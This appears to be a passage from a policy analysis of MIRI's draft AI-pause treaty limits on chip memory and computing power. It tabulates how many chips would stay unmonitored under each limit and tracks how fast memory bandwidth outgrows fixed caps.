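The memory limit was added later. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, counts only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the change. Someone could secretly train a large model on thousands of small clusters, each below the limit, connected over the internet. In MIRI's simulations, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of doing this and requires five times as many clusters, which makes it easier to detect.

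Although MIRI added the memory limit because of training, it has a large effect on inference chips. The table shows how many chips could stay outside monitored facilities under each limit:

| Chip | Allowed by TPP | Allowed by memory | Allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | About 52 | 15 | 15 |
| Rubin | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 26 | 2,560 | 26 |

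Without the memory limit, someone could keep 106 H20s, with 424 TB/s of bandwidth, unmonitored. With it, the maximum is 13 chips and 52 TB/s, almost the same bandwidth as 16 H100s. For the H20, then, a limit on capacity does the work of a limit on bandwidth. The arithmetic limit takes care of the Groq 3, which a DRAM bandwidth limit misses. (MIRI's explanation mentions only high-bandwidth memory, while the draft covers all "accelerator memory". The PRO 5500's figure depends on the broader wording.)

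Under the draft, inspectors would distinguish training from inference by checking what the chips are doing. They would have continuous physical access at first, and the parties would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to take over some of the inspection. The draft also provides for tracking new production. The notes to *Article VI* in If Anyone Builds It mention HBM as one of several parts made by so few companies that monitoring is feasible.

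### How quickly a fixed number ages

| Year | Nvidia chip | Bandwidth, TB/s | Compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | H200 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | B300 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 19.2 | 5.7 |

Bandwidth has grown 5.7-fold in four years, doubling about every 19 months. The American limit of 6.5 TB/s, which took effect in January 2026, is 81% of the B300's bandwidth and 34% of Rubin's.

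Official roadmaps are little help in planning ahead. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin in 2025, then raised its target to 22 TB/s to catch up with AMD. The chip's current figure is 19.2 TB/s, almost 1.5 times the original.

If officials don't raise a bandwidth limit, ordinary products gradually reach it. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from 1.0 TB/s in 2022 to 1.8 TB/s in 2025. Another increase by the same factor would bring it to 3.2 TB/s, above the 3 TB/s cap tested here.

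They could instead tie the limit to the best chip on sale. A cap at about 90% of that chip's bandwidth would have been 3 TB/s in 2022, based on the H100, and would be 17 TB/s based on Rubin. This approach would preserve a lead over a rival, but it would now permit the B300, which has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit throughput. It would also permit the H100, which can still train everything it could train in 2022.
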